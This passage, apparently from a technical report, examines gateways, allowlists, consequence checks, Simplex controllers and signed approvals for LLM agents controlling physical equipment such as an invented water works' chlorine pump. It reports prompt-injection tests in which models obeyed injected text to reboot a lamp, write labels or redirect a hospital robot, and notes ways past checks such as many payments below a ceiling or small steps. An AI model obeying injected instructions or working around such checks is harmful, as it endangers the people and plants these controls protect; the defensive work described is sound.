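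The audit describes defaults, and developers can add their own checks. Mellafe Zuvic read fixed versions of the public code, did not examine Stripe's remote service, and does not claim that any of the products has a specific vulnerability. Mellafe Zuvic also designed the remedy and wrote most of its tests. But the central finding is easy to verify in the public code and has some independent support. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports 617 security findings from an automated scan of agents' code, of which 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Automated scanners raise false alarms, so these figures are only a rough guide.

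ScopeGate's payment ceiling applies to each transaction separately, so it would allow any number of payments just below the ceiling. A pump at the water works would need limits on running totals as well as on single commands.

### The Device Context Protocol

Yang's Device Context Protocol, published in May 2026, builds several layers of the allowlist into the description of a device. This description, called a manifest, lists everything the device can do. An entry for pump 2 might look like this:

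```
- name: set_rate
  params:
    rate: { type: float, unit: L/h, range: [1.6, 4.0] }
  capability: pump2.write
```

The last line names the right a caller needs. At the start of a session, the protocol's gateway, called the Bridge, issues a signed token that lists the caller's rights and expires after a set time. For every call, the Bridge checks that the token is valid and includes the right, that the operation and its parameters exist, and that each value has the correct type and is in range. It refuses the call at the first failed check, before sending anything to the device.

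The tool description given to the model also includes the unit, which should make confusion less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the model calculates in millilitres per minute, it can still send 43, and then only the range check blocks that value.

#### The test with a lamp

Yang tested the checks on a smart lamp with three tools, for setting its brightness, changing its text label and rebooting it. Yang gave five language models 60 adversarial prompts, three times each. The prompts covered out-of-range numbers, confused units, wrong types, unknown operations, actions beyond the caller's rights, and prompt injection. The models produced 675 usable tool calls, and Yang ran each one through the checks of four systems: the new protocol, plain MCP, a version of MCP for small devices, and OpenAPI, a common format for describing web services.

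| Type of call | Calls | Refused by Yang's protocol | Refused by OpenAPI | Refused by plain MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the caller's rights | 138 | 138 | 138 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 160 | 125 | 125 | 2 |

All 138 calls in the first row tried to reboot the lamp with a token that did not include that right. A program that checks requested rights against a list should refuse them all, so the perfect score mainly shows that the code works. The zero for MCP is more informative. MCP's tool descriptions have no field for the caller's rights, so anyone who connects a device through plain MCP has to add this check separately.

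The model obeyed the injected text and tried to reboot the lamp in only 7 of the 160 injection calls, and the protocol stopped all seven. In the other 153, the model copied the injected text into the lamp's label. Limits on the label's length and characters caught 118 of these and let 35 through. A strange label is only a nuisance, so the 78% refusal rate is weak evidence of how often the protocol would prevent physical harm. The result does show how hard it is to write an allowlist for free text, because a maintenance note, unlike a pump rate, has no minimum and maximum to check.

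A well-written OpenAPI description did exactly as well as the new protocol in both rows. Yang claims, fairly, that the new protocol gets these results on chips far too small for ordinary web software. The water works' gateway has plenty of memory, so it could use either.

Yang designed the protocol, tested it and changed it after a first run. In that run the protocol refused only 30% of the injection calls, against 50% for OpenAPI, because it could not limit the length or characters of a text. Yang added both limits and ran the same 295 calls again, and the two systems tied. The figures in the table come from a later, larger set of calls, but a design that its author has adjusted to one set of attacks will tend to do well on similar ones.

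The five models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax, and were not the strongest of 2026. Yang left testing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for later work. Stronger models might attempt fewer forbidden calls, but checking a caller's rights would produce the same result whichever model made the call.

The protocol refused only 11% of calls when the request contained an out-of-range number and 6% when it confused units, because the models had already corrected most of the mistakes. When asked to set the brightness to 200, for example, they usually sent 100. That is harmless for a lamp, but an agent at the water works told to set the pump to 26 L/h might also send 4.0, the highest value its tool description permits. That value would pass the range check, and only the limit on step size would stop it.

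Yang says that the protocol's tokens cannot restrict individual parameters or how often a caller acts, and lists both kinds of limit as open design questions.

### Policy languages for agents

A small list can sit in a configuration file. When an agent has dozens of tools and its permissions depend on the task, a language made for such rules becomes useful. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present one in which each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. The pump's range would look roughly like this:

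```
allow set_rate when { 1.6 ≤ rate and rate ≤ 4.0 }
  fallback: request user inspection
```

In Progent, rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. When Progent blocks a call, its fallback can stop the agent, ask a person, or send the agent an error message so that it can try something else.

More unusually, Progent has a language model write rules for each task and revise them as the agent learns more. If the operator asks for a dose of 1.4 mg/L in the main pipe, the model could lower the maximum for that task from 4.0 to 2.8 L/h. An injected request for 3.5 L/h would then fail, even if it was made in small steps.

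But a model that reads hostile text might also loosen the rules. A solver, a program for settling logical questions, therefore compares the old and new rules. If the old rules already allowed every call that the new ones allow, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it counts as an expansion and needs approval. A new range of 2.0 to 4.2 L/h would be an expansion even though it is narrower than the old range, because it allows 4.1, which the old range did not.

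Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers automatically approved every expansion of the permissions to imitate a careless user, so these low figures don't depend on an alert person. With the initial rules alone, the AgentDojo figure was 2.5%. The tests involved no physical machines, and Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the actions the task needs.

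*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still relies on a language model to filter out malicious instructions, and may relax its restrictions when a tool returns hostile text. The solver would flag such a relaxation, but this helps only if somebody reviews it, so a plant should never approve relaxations automatically. Progent also accepts fixed rules written by people, and the model's rules can't override their prohibitions. The works could use these fixed rules to forbid everything outside 1.6 to 4.0 L/h and let the model choose only within those limits.

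#### Permissions that run out

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes permissions that an agent uses up. Each permission can restrict a number to a range and has a quota, such as one e-mail or two deletions. A call needs a permission on both the user's list and the application's list. Agenra deducts from the quota before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails. This is also the right choice for a pump, because when a reply is lost, the gateway cannot determine whether the PLC has already changed the rate.

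Neither language can express all the rules for pump 2 directly. Progent's conditions can refer only to the arguments of the current call, and Agenra counts calls rather than litres per hour. An engineer could instead give the agent a tool that changes the rate by between −0.4 and +0.4 L/h, with a quota of two calls, which limits the total change to 0.8 L/h. But the rule couldn't check the final rate, because the message contains only the change. Agenra also has no timed reset, so the quota would not renew the next day, and Agenra could not enforce the 30-minute limit. For one pump, a few lines of ordinary code in the gateway are simpler than either language.

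### Who may change the list

Anyone who can edit the list can give the agent any power, so the agent must not be able to edit it. Mellafe Zuvic goes further and says no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly or during preparation, which rules out Progent's method. This strict view is right for the outer limits of a chlorine pump, because there are only a few numbers and a process engineer should know the reason for each. A model's suggestion for the narrower limits of a single task can do little harm if it can only tighten the rules.

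At the works, the process engineer could propose a change, a second engineer could review it, and a security administrator could install it with a new version number. None of them should be able to do all three alone. The exception is an emergency, when any operator on duty should be able to tighten a limit immediately.

A reviewer who looks only at the changed line can miss the change's effects, particularly when each permission can be used only a limited number of times. This example adapts one from Shivakumar and colleagues. Suppose an agent has two permissions, listed in this order: change pump 2 once, and change pump 1 once. The gateway uses the first permission on the list that fits. A manager then widens the first permission to cover either pump. If the agent changes pump 1 first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer change pump 2, which the original list allowed. It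 can instead change pump 1 a second time, which nobody intended.

To catch such cases, the researchers' software tries to prove that every sequence of calls that worked under the old list will work under the new one. In a test on 51 changes the researchers had written themselves, it confirmed all 21 that kept the existing sequences working and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers stress that passing this check doesn't make a change safe. In one of their examples, raising a quota kept every existing task working but also let the agent send a confidential report's summary a second time.

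The works can get much of the benefit from a file of test commands and their expected answers. The file would include the four requests from the morning described above, a NaN, a command for pump 1, and a pair of steps on either side of midnight. The gateway's software runs the whole file before it accepts a new list, and rejects the list if any answer is unexpected.

### Lists that are too tight or too loose

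A list that is too strict blocks legitimate work. Suppose the agent raises the pump from 2.4 to 3.2 L/h, the most it may change the rate in a day, and an hour later the analyser shows that this was too much. The rules above now prevent it from lowering the rate, because reductions also count towards the daily total. The engineer could exclude any step back towards the last rate that a person approved. The agent could then return to 2.4 L/h without help, while its increases would still be limited to a total of 0.8 L/h a day.

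Frequent refusals also tempt staff to weaken the limits, as false alarms did at Taum Sauk. Past records can help staff set the budget. If operators moved the pump by more than 0.8 L/h on 15 days last year, the budget will probably cause about 15 interruptions a year, which is tolerable. If they did so on 200 days, the budget is too tight, or the process varies too much for this kind of rule.

Commands that only read data rarely need checks as strict as commands that change something. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a strict check that compares each tool call with a plan of the task, and it flagged many calls that only read information. The researchers sorted the 69 tools they tested into 44 that read the user's own data, one that fetches web pages, and 24 that write or send something. They then let the 44 through,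 because reading does no harm until a misled agent writes or sends something. They kept the web tool restricted because a web address can itself carry data out. At the works, the agent could read the flow meter freely but still need permission for every change to the pump.

The same system passes flagged calls to a second language model, which can allow those that the task requires. That may be reasonable for e-mail, but for the pump it would bring back the uncertainty that the list was meant to remove, so a person should decide whether to allow flagged calls.

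A list that is too loose is harder to notice, because nothing goes wrong at first. A common cause is a tool that does too much, such as one that uploads a whole day's dosing schedule. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this kind of problem with a closed catalogue of ten security measures. Language models propose measures for a network gateway, but ordinary software activates only those in the catalogue, and only in combinations that don't conflict and that stay within fixed limits on computing power, memory, delay and energy. The system does not control physical equipment, but the works could copy the idea by having an engineer prepare five dosing schedules and letting the agent choose among them.

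A list of permitted actions reduces flexibility. *Contextual Agent Security* (Bagdasaryan, 2025) argues that hand-written policies were good enough while computer systems acted only in limited contexts, and that the same action can be right or wrong depending on its purpose. A chlorine pump still operates in a fairly limited context, so a hand-written list suits it better than it would suit an office assistant, but a fixed range doesn't account for the water flow.

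Lists also tend to become more permissive over time. An engineer may widen a permitted range for a week of repairs, and the wider range may still be in force a year later. Every temporary permission should therefore have an end date, when the gateway automatically restores the old limit.

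## How can a permitted command be checked for its physical effect?

A permitted command can still be dangerous if conditions in the plant have changed. Suppose the agent at the invented water works requests a rate of 2.8 L/h from pump 2, which doses the main pipe. The allowlist permits it because the signature is valid, the rate is between 1.6 and 4.0 L/h, and the increase is only 0.4 L/h. At the normal flow of 100 cubic metres an hour, the dose would be 1.4 mg/L. But a large customer has shut down for the day and the flow has fallen to 40 cubic metres an hour, so the dose would be 50 × 2.8 ÷ 40 = 3.5 mg/L, which exceeds the works' illustrative upper limit of 2.0 mg/L.

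None of the limits in the allowlist depends on the flow. A consequence check reads the flow meter and calculates the dose before the gateway releases the command. If the works also sets a lower limit of 0.8 mg/L, the dose formula gives a range of safe pump rates for each flow:

0.016 × flow ≤ pump rate ≤ 0.04 × flow

| Water flow (m³/h) | Lowest safe rate (L/h) | Highest safe rate (L/h) |
|---|---|---|
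| 100 | 1.60 | 4.0 |
| 70 | 1.12 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 1.0 |

The allowlist's fixed range matches the top row, so it is right only at the normal flow. At a flow of 25, no rate satisfies both the allowlist and the dose limits, so the agent couldn't correct the dose overnight. The works should widen the fixed range to 0.4–4.0 L/h and let the consequence check narrow it.

### Predict first, then release

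In general, let *x* be the present state of the plant, *a* the command, *f* a model that predicts the next state, and *S* the set of safe states. The gateway releases the command only if *f*(*x*, *a*) lies in *S*. For the pump, *x* is the flow, *a* is the requested rate, *f* is the dose formula, and *S* contains the doses from 0.8 to 2.0 mg/L.

This rule has a gap even when the model is perfect, because it applies only when somebody sends a command. If the flow falls afterwards, the rule does nothing until the agent's next request, and refusing that request leaves the pump at its old rate. Something other than the agent must therefore be able to change the rate.

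### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture keeps a trusted controller ready to take over from an untrusted one. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi wanted to make it safe to upgrade software in a running plant. They describe a factory where researchers had found better setpoints but the line manager refused to install them. The technician who wrote the PLC programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped the whole process.

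Simplex uses controllers that may behave differently as long as each meets the safety requirements. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Majority voting among several copies of a program doesn't achieve this, because upgrading a minority of the copies changes nothing, and upgrading a majority would let a faulty version win the vote.

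At the water works, the agent would be the untrusted controller. The trusted controller could be a single line in the PLC that sets the pump rate to 0.024 × flow. This gives a dose of 1.2 mg/L at any flow and stops the pump when the water stops. A small decision program, also in the PLC, would select which controller sets the pump rate.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the trusted controller, starting from there, can keep the plant within the recoverable states from then on. The decision program has to switch to that controller while the plant is still in such a state, which means before it reaches a limit. Suppose the flow can fall by at most 5 cubic metres an hour between the program's one-minute checks. At 2.8 L/h, the dose reaches 2.0 mg/L when the flow falls to 70. The program should therefore switch as soon as the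 flow is below 75, because it could be below 70 by the next check.

Sha and colleagues assume that the controllers can observe and control the state of the plant. The guarantee also requires the safety controller and the decision program to work correctly in every control cycle, so a crash in the operating system beneath them can remove it, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts these two components on a separate chip and also monitors the computer for signs of intrusion. Putting them in the PLC instead of the gateway similarly separates them from the agent, though not from someone who can reprogram the PLC.

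A trusted controller is easy to write for a dosing pump and harder for most other machines, but it may only need to do one thing well. In Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft flying into the ground, the trusted controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the trusted controller's behaviour while the system runs, so the controller need not be proved safe in advance. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes give unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevent collisions.

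### Shields for learned policies

A shield restricts what a learned controller can do, both during training and afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must not overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and customers draw off 0 to 1. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

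Suppose the tank contains 94 litres and the controller sends a command to open the valve. A check that looks one second ahead would allow it, because the level will be at most 96 litres by then. But the valve then has to stay open for two more seconds, in which the level can reach 100. By the time a one-second check predicts a problem, no permitted command can prevent it. The shield therefore blocks commands to open the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres.

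Software calculates such limits before the controller starts by treating the problem as a game. The environment sets the inflow and outflow, the controller sets the valve position, and the controller loses if the tank ever overflows or runs dry. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing whatever the environment does. A shield allows only actions certain to keep the tank in that region. It blocks an action only if some behaviour that the model allows could lead to a violation, so it is as permissive as it can be.

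The model can be rough, but it must include everything the real tank might do. If a new supply pump delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102. The proof does not rule this out, because it counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller. Size is another difficulty, since even this tank, with one valve and one level, produced a game with 602 states.

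A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the controller has chosen it. With replacement, the controller may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The list suits an LLM agent better. At a flow of 40, the gateway could give the agent an allowed range of 0.64 to 1.6 L/h. The gateway would still have to check the request on arrival, since the flow may change while the model is composing it.

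### Control barrier functions

Shields usually deal with a limited number of states and actions. Control barrier functions do a similar job for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or pressure. An engineer defines a function *h* of the plant's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use the condition

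d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. A plant that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition therefore stays there.

The same tank shows how this works if its valve can be partly open and has no minimum opening time. Let *h* be the space left in the tank, 100 minus the level, and let α(*h*) = 0.1*h*. If the engineer assumes that nobody is drawing water, the condition becomes

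inflow ≤ 0.1 × (100 − level)

At 60 litres this limit would have no effect, because it would allow 4 litres a second, which is more than the valve can deliver. At 90 litres it allows 1 litre a second, and at 100 litres it allows none.

A controller can then pass each command through a filter that makes the smallest change needed to satisfy the condition. If the command is for 2 litres a second at 90 litres, the filter reduces it to 1. Ames and colleagues tested the method on simulated cruise control, where the driver's chosen speed can conflict with the distance to the car in front. The software treats the distance as a fixed requirement and reduces the speed when necessary to meet it.

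The method assumes an equation for how the plant changes and how commands affect it. It also assumes that the equipment can carry out the correction, which it can't do if the valve sticks. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) shows that if noise or a modelling error pushes the plant just outside the safe set, a controller that satisfies the condition drives it back. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) examines how well the guarantee holds when the equation itself has errors.

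Such a filter suits a learned controller that sends a new value every few seconds. Refusing an LLM agent's command is usually better than correcting it, because a silent correction would hide the agent's mistake from the staff.

### TwinGridShield's test on a model power grid

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) applies the release rule to an LLM agent that operates a power grid. The agent may change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers or do nothing. A program checks that the command has a valid form, then applies it to a copy of the grid's present state and calculates where the power would flow. It releases the command only if the network stays connected, every line and generator stays within its limits, and the disconnected load stays below a set limit. Otherwise, it blocks the command and sends a list of the violated limits to a person or a separately certified controller.

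Rafy tested this on the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard model with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 branches (lines and transformers). The standard model has no suitable branch limits, so Rafy invented some. A random source, not a language model, proposed the commands. Rafy set it to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time in 500 attacked trials and 6% in 500 ordinary ones. Four methods then handled the same proposals. The right-hand column is calculated from Rafy's totals for all 1,000 trials.

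| Method | Unsafe commands released, attacked trials | Unsafe commands released, ordinary trials |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 421 | 40 |
| Check of the command's form | 421 | 40 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 | 40 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0 |

Checking the form of commands stopped none of the unsafe ones, because Rafy gave them all a valid form. The text filter blocked attacks that contained one of four visible markers, but let through disguised instructions and those hidden in a retrieved procedure. It also stopped none of the 40 unsafe commands in ordinary trials, which contained no hostile text. Checking a command's consequences has the advantage of working the same way whether an attacker or an honest mistake produced the command.

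The zero is weak evidence because Rafy decided which commands were unsafe by using the same model, grid state, branch limits and rules as the check. A command therefore counted as unsafe exactly when TwinGridShield was programmed to refuse it, and any other result would have meant a bug. The finding that it blocked no safe commands is weak evidence for the same reason. Rafy says the zero shows only that the program follows its own rule. The 421 comes from the 84% setting, so it does not measure how easily attackers can mislead language models.

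#### When the model is wrong

In a more useful experiment, Rafy counted how many unsafe commands the check accepted when its information was slightly wrong. Rafy either varied the true load at each connection point at random or set every true branch limit below the one in the model.

| Size of the error | Unsafe commands accepted, loads wrong | Unsafe commands accepted, branch limits too high |
|---|---|---|
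| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The load errors were random in both directions, up to the size shown, so they partly cancelled out. The errors in the limits were much worse because they all went in the same direction. Such errors are plausible, since an overhead line can safely carry less power on a hot, still day than on a cold, windy one.

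Even the 30.09% figure leaves out some bad cases. Rafy excluded trials in which the grid was already outside its true limits before the command, which removed 159 of 1,000 trials at the 20% limit error. That was reasonable for measuring the check's decisions, but a real operator would still have to deal with a grid that was overloaded while the model showed it as safe.

The usual remedy is a safety margin. If the works' flow meter can read up to 10% too high, the gateway can refuse any command with a predicted dose above 1.8 mg/L, which keeps the true dose at or below 1.98 mg/L. Rafy suggests margins for branch limits too, but warns that they would block some safe commands.

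#### Testing the guarantee's assumptions

Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside the programmed safe set, provided that three assumptions hold:

- Every request to the equipment passes through the check.
- The equipment carries out only released commands.
- The model exactly predicts the quantities that define the safe set.

The proof assumes that the model predicts the real state correctly. The check releases a command only if the predicted state is safe, so the real state will be safe too. Each of the proof's assumptions is harder to satisfy than it looks.

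A plant can make the gateway the agent's only route to the equipment, but it shouldn't do the same for operators, who need the local panel in an emergency. The PLC also acts on its own, and on a power grid, protective equipment opens breakers automatically. The state can therefore change between the gateway's check of a command and the equipment's response to it. TwinGridShield took less than half a millisecond for 95% of its decisions, so in a real control room the age of the measurements would probably matter far more than the calculation time.

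With plain Modbus, the assumption about the equipment holds only if a firewall stops other computers from writing to the PLC. Even then, a fault could keep the pump at 2.4 L/h after a command for 2.8 L/h. If the gateway relies on its own record, it will start its next prediction from the wrong rate, so it should read the pump's actual speed first.

A command's effect on a real plant cannot be predicted exactly. If a technician refills the works' tank with a solution of 60 grams per litre instead of 50, every dose is 20% higher than calculated, and a predicted 2.0 mg/L is actually 2.4 mg/L. Rafy's calculation covers active power flow but not voltage, so a command could pass every check and still cause a voltage problem.

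The guarantee also covers only the limits that somebody has programmed, so a forgotten minimum dose would go unchecked.

### False measurements

TwinGridShield treats the measurements it receives as accurate. If pump 2's flow meter sticks at 100 while the true flow is 40, the gateway will calculate 1.4 mg/L and release a command that produces 3.5 mg/L. The Simplex backup rule uses the same meter, so it would also fail, setting 2.4 L/h and producing 3.0 mg/L.

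A second flow meter helps if the gateway uses the more cautious reading for each dose limit. If one meter reads 100 and the other 92, the gateway should calculate the maximum dose from the lower reading, which gives 3.68 L/h, and the minimum dose from the higher reading, which gives 1.6 L/h. If the readings differ by more than, say, 10%, it should refuse any dose increase and call an operator.

The meters should also be of different types or in different places, because identical instruments can fail together. At Taum Sauk, the level sensors shared loose pipes. The chlorine analyser independently checks the flow meter, although its readings arrive ten minutes late.

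A reading can also be correct but old. If the network connection to the meter fails, many programs keep displaying the last value. Each measurement therefore needs a timestamp, and the gateway should not use measurements more than a few seconds old in its calculations. Rafy also recommends checking the age of measurements, but did not test the effect of an outdated map of the grid's connections.

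### Slow effects and sequences of commands

A prediction has to cover enough time to include the slowest important effect. A rate of 2.8 L/h is safe at 22:00, when the flow is 100, but far too high by 02:00, when the flow has fallen to 25. The gateway could use a forecast of the night's demand, or the approval could expire after half an hour unless the gateway renews it.

A simpler solution is to have the agent request a dose, such as 1.4 mg/L, instead of a pump rate. The PLC can then calculate the rate from the flow every second, so the pump slows from 2.8 to 0.7 L/h overnight without another command. This removes the problem as long as the flow meter works, so it is worth considering before buying a more complicated check.

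Sequences of commands are harder to check, because each command can be safe by itself but reduce the safety margin for the next. On a power grid, an agent might open one line for maintenance and stay within every limit, but leave the neighbouring line close to its limit. An ordinary fault an hour later would overload it. Rafy's check tests only the state immediately after each command, so it would allow the command to open the first line. Grid engineers also calculate what would happen if any one important component failed, which Rafy leaves to future work.

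If an agent uploads a whole day's dosing schedule, the gateway can simulate it hour by hour against the expected flow and refuse the entire schedule if any hour is unsafe. It should repeat the check during the day, since the actual flow may differ from the forecast. If the agent sends its commands one by one, the gateway can't check later commands in advance, so it has to keep the plant in a state from which it can recover, whatever the agent requests next, as Simplex and shields do.

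### Safe commands for an unauthorised purpose

None of these checks shows whether anybody wanted the command. For example, the supplier's manual gives a rate of 3.5 L/h, which produces a safe dose of 1.75 mg/L at the normal flow, and the agent could reach that rate in steps small enough for the allowlist to permit.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) examines this problem in robots. In its example, a hospital robot has to take medicine to nurse station 101, but its camera picks up a printed notice directing all packages to station 103. The robot can drive to station 103 without hitting anything, so a safety check would not stop it.

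One proposed solution is a signed mission. Software turns the operator's request into a list of fields, including the robot, the permitted actions and objects, the destination, numerical limits and an expiry time. The operator confirms and signs it. One check then compares each action with the mission, and a second, independent check tests whether the action is physically safe. The robot moves only if the action passes both. The system also records where each piece of information came from, so text captured by the camera can inform the plan but can't change the destination.

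Chepuri and Srivastava wrote eleven actions that were unauthorised but physically safe. Because the actions were safe, the safety check alone accepted all eleven. The two checks together rejected all eleven and still accepted seven legitimate actions. The researchers then gave false instructions to two language models in 240 trials. The models proposed an action outside the mission in 109 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected all of those actions.

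| Model | Trials | Actions outside the mission | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 120 | 23 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 120 | 86 | 86 |

The difference between the models is a good reason not to rely on a model's own judgement. The perfect rejection rate is less impressive, because ordinary software can easily compare a proposed destination with a signed one. The researchers tested proposed actions in software, without a physical robot or a full simulator.

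At the water works, the operator could sign a mission that allows the agent to raise the main pipe's dose to at most 1.4 mg/L before 10:00. The gateway would then refuse a rate of 3.5 L/h, which would give 1.75 mg/L, even if the agent approached it in small steps. This works well for occasional requests. It is less useful for an agent that adjusts the dose all day, because its mission would have to cover every normal adjustment, and an injected command could be mistaken for one of them.

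The mission can also be wrong. In an early test, the robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission omitted that condition. AuthGuard-R therefore accepted an unjustified return, and rejected the same action once the researchers had added the condition. A wrong measurement can also cause both checks to approve a delivery to the wrong room, for example if the robot's positioning system reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103.

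## When should a command wait for a person, and what follows a refusal?

The gateway at the invented water works can run every check described so far without involving anyone, but some commands should also wait for a person's approval. If every command waits, the operators will soon approve them out of habit, so the works has to decide which ones are worth an interruption. It also has to plan for refusals, because refusing a command leaves the plant as it was, which may be dangerous.

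### Three classes of command

Morrison and Whiteside (2026), in *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions*, sort commands by what they could do to the physical process. Their Internet-Draft describes a Command Authority Envelope, a signed bundle of evidence that accompanies each command from an agent. It can contain five things:

- the agent's identity
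- the principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent acts for
- a grant signed by the principal, which names the asset, the operation, the agent and an expiry date
- an approval receipt from a named person
- an audit record.

The gateway refuses a command if its envelope lacks anything that its class requires.

| Class | At the water works | What the envelope must contain |
|---|---|---|
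| Observe | Reading the flow meter | Identity and audit record, if the plant applies the scheme to readings at all |
| Adjust | Moving pump 2 from 2.4 to 2.8 L/h at the normal flow | Identity, principal, grant and audit record, with an approval receipt recommended |
| State-change | Restarting the pump after a repair, or going outside the range agreed in advance | All five, including the approval receipt |

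Each plant uses its own hazard analysis to assign commands to classes. The operation's name isn't enough to determine the class. A request for 2.8 L/h is a routine adjustment at the normal flow but, as calculated earlier, far too high at 40 cubic metres an hour. The gateway therefore has to calculate the dose before it can choose the class. Morrison and Whiteside forbid moving a command to a lower class to avoid asking a person.

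The classes also offer an alternative to refusal when the agent has used up its daily budget. In the earlier example, the gateway refused a step from 3.2 to 3.6 L/h only because the agent had already moved the pump by 0.8 L/h that day. The works could treat this request as a state-change and ask an operator to approve it, since 3.6 L/h gives a safe 1.8 mg/L at the normal flow. But an approval should not override the dose limits. An operator with a good reason to exceed them can use the pump's own panel.

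The envelope is an individual proposal that the IETF has not endorsed. Morrison (2026) wrote version 01 alone in July, under the same title, and reported no interoperable implementation. Version 02, dated 31 August, lists none either, although software exists for several components. It also does not specify how to combine the five parts into one message, so two manufacturers could both follow the draft and build gateways that can't read each other's envelopes.

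The July version required only a lasting record that identified the person who approved the command. Under Version 02, the approver must personally sign the exact action, and the gateway must be able to verify the signature offline and accept it only once. The gateway must also remember used approvals after a restart, because otherwise a power cut would make them valid again.

### What an approval receipt proves

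The receipt format comes from another individual draft, Schrock's *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (2026). For the step to 3.6 L/h, it would work roughly like this:

1. The approval software writes the request in a fixed form, including the pump, the operation, the value and the agent's name, and calculates a digest of it.
2. It adds the approver's name, the rule that requires approval, the gateway that will check the receipt, a random number and an expiry time.
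3. The approver's phone or security key shows the request and signs it after a fingerprint or PIN.
4. The gateway recalculates the digest from the command it is about to release, checks the signature and marks the receipt as used.

If the agent changes 3.6 to 3.9 after approval, the digests no longer match and the gateway refuses the command. An agent can't approve an action it proposed. The approver signs refusals as well as approvals, so an operator who said no can prove it later.

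Schrock lists things a receipt doesn't prove, including that the approver understood the action, that the action was safe, and that it happened. The link between a key and a person depends on a directory of approvers. If three operators on a shift share one security key, the receipt shows only that one of them signed.

The display is another weak point, because malicious software could show 2.8 L/h while the key signs a request for 3.9 L/h. Schrock requires the signing software to generate the display from the exact action it is about to sign, but an ordinary receipt can't prove that it did so. An optional extension provides evidence of what the software was meant to display, but not of whether the person saw it.

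The gateway may also release an approved command and then lose contact with the PLC. Morrison and Whiteside call this outcome "unresolved". The gateway must not report the command as performed or refused, and must not ask the agent what happened. A retry counts as a new action, so retrying a state-change needs a fresh approval. This is right for a command that toggles a valve, but seems excessive for "set the rate to 3.6", which does no harm if repeated. The gateway can often find out whether a rate command took effect by reading the pump's actual speed.

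### Select-before-operate

Electricity companies have long used a two-step command called select-before-operate. In DNP3, the first message names the point to control, such as a breaker, and the action. The device checks that it can carry out the action, reserves the point and repeats the request. The second message, "operate", must match the first and arrive before a timer runs out. IEC 61850 has a similar sequence. The two steps catch a corrupted message or a wrong breaker number and give a person at a screen a moment to notice a mistake.

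An agent can send both messages within milliseconds, so the second message may not reflect a separate decision. *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation* (Das, 2026), a third individual draft, therefore requires the operate message to come with authority for that exact point and value. In one example, the authority covers a pressure of 8.0 bar but the write is for 18.0 bar, so the equipment does not move. DNP3 devices already compare the two messages, so the extra check matters mainly when the value changes between the approval and the first message, because both messages then contain the same wrong value.

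Having a person approve the command before the gateway sends the select and operate messages is more practical than having the agent select and a person operate. Selection timers are usually short, and people in one of the experiments below took about half a minute to review a request properly. Plain Modbus has no selection step, so the works has to rely on the approval receipt alone for the chlorine pump.

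### Time to decide

Conditions at the plant can change while a request waits for approval. Schrock's sample approval is valid for 15 minutes, which is reasonable for the bank transfer it describes. Suppose an operator approves dosing at 2.8 L/h when the flow is 100 cubic metres an hour, and the flow then falls by 5 every minute, the fastest fall assumed earlier. The dose would reach the 2.0 mg/L limit after 6 minutes and 5.6 mg/L after 15.

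Das requires the last component before the equipment to check a queued command again at release, including the operating mode and the interlocks. The maintenance permit may also have expired while the command waited. At the water works, the gateway should repeat the dose calculation too. A short expiry time is still useful, because the reason for the approval may no longer apply even if the dose is safe.

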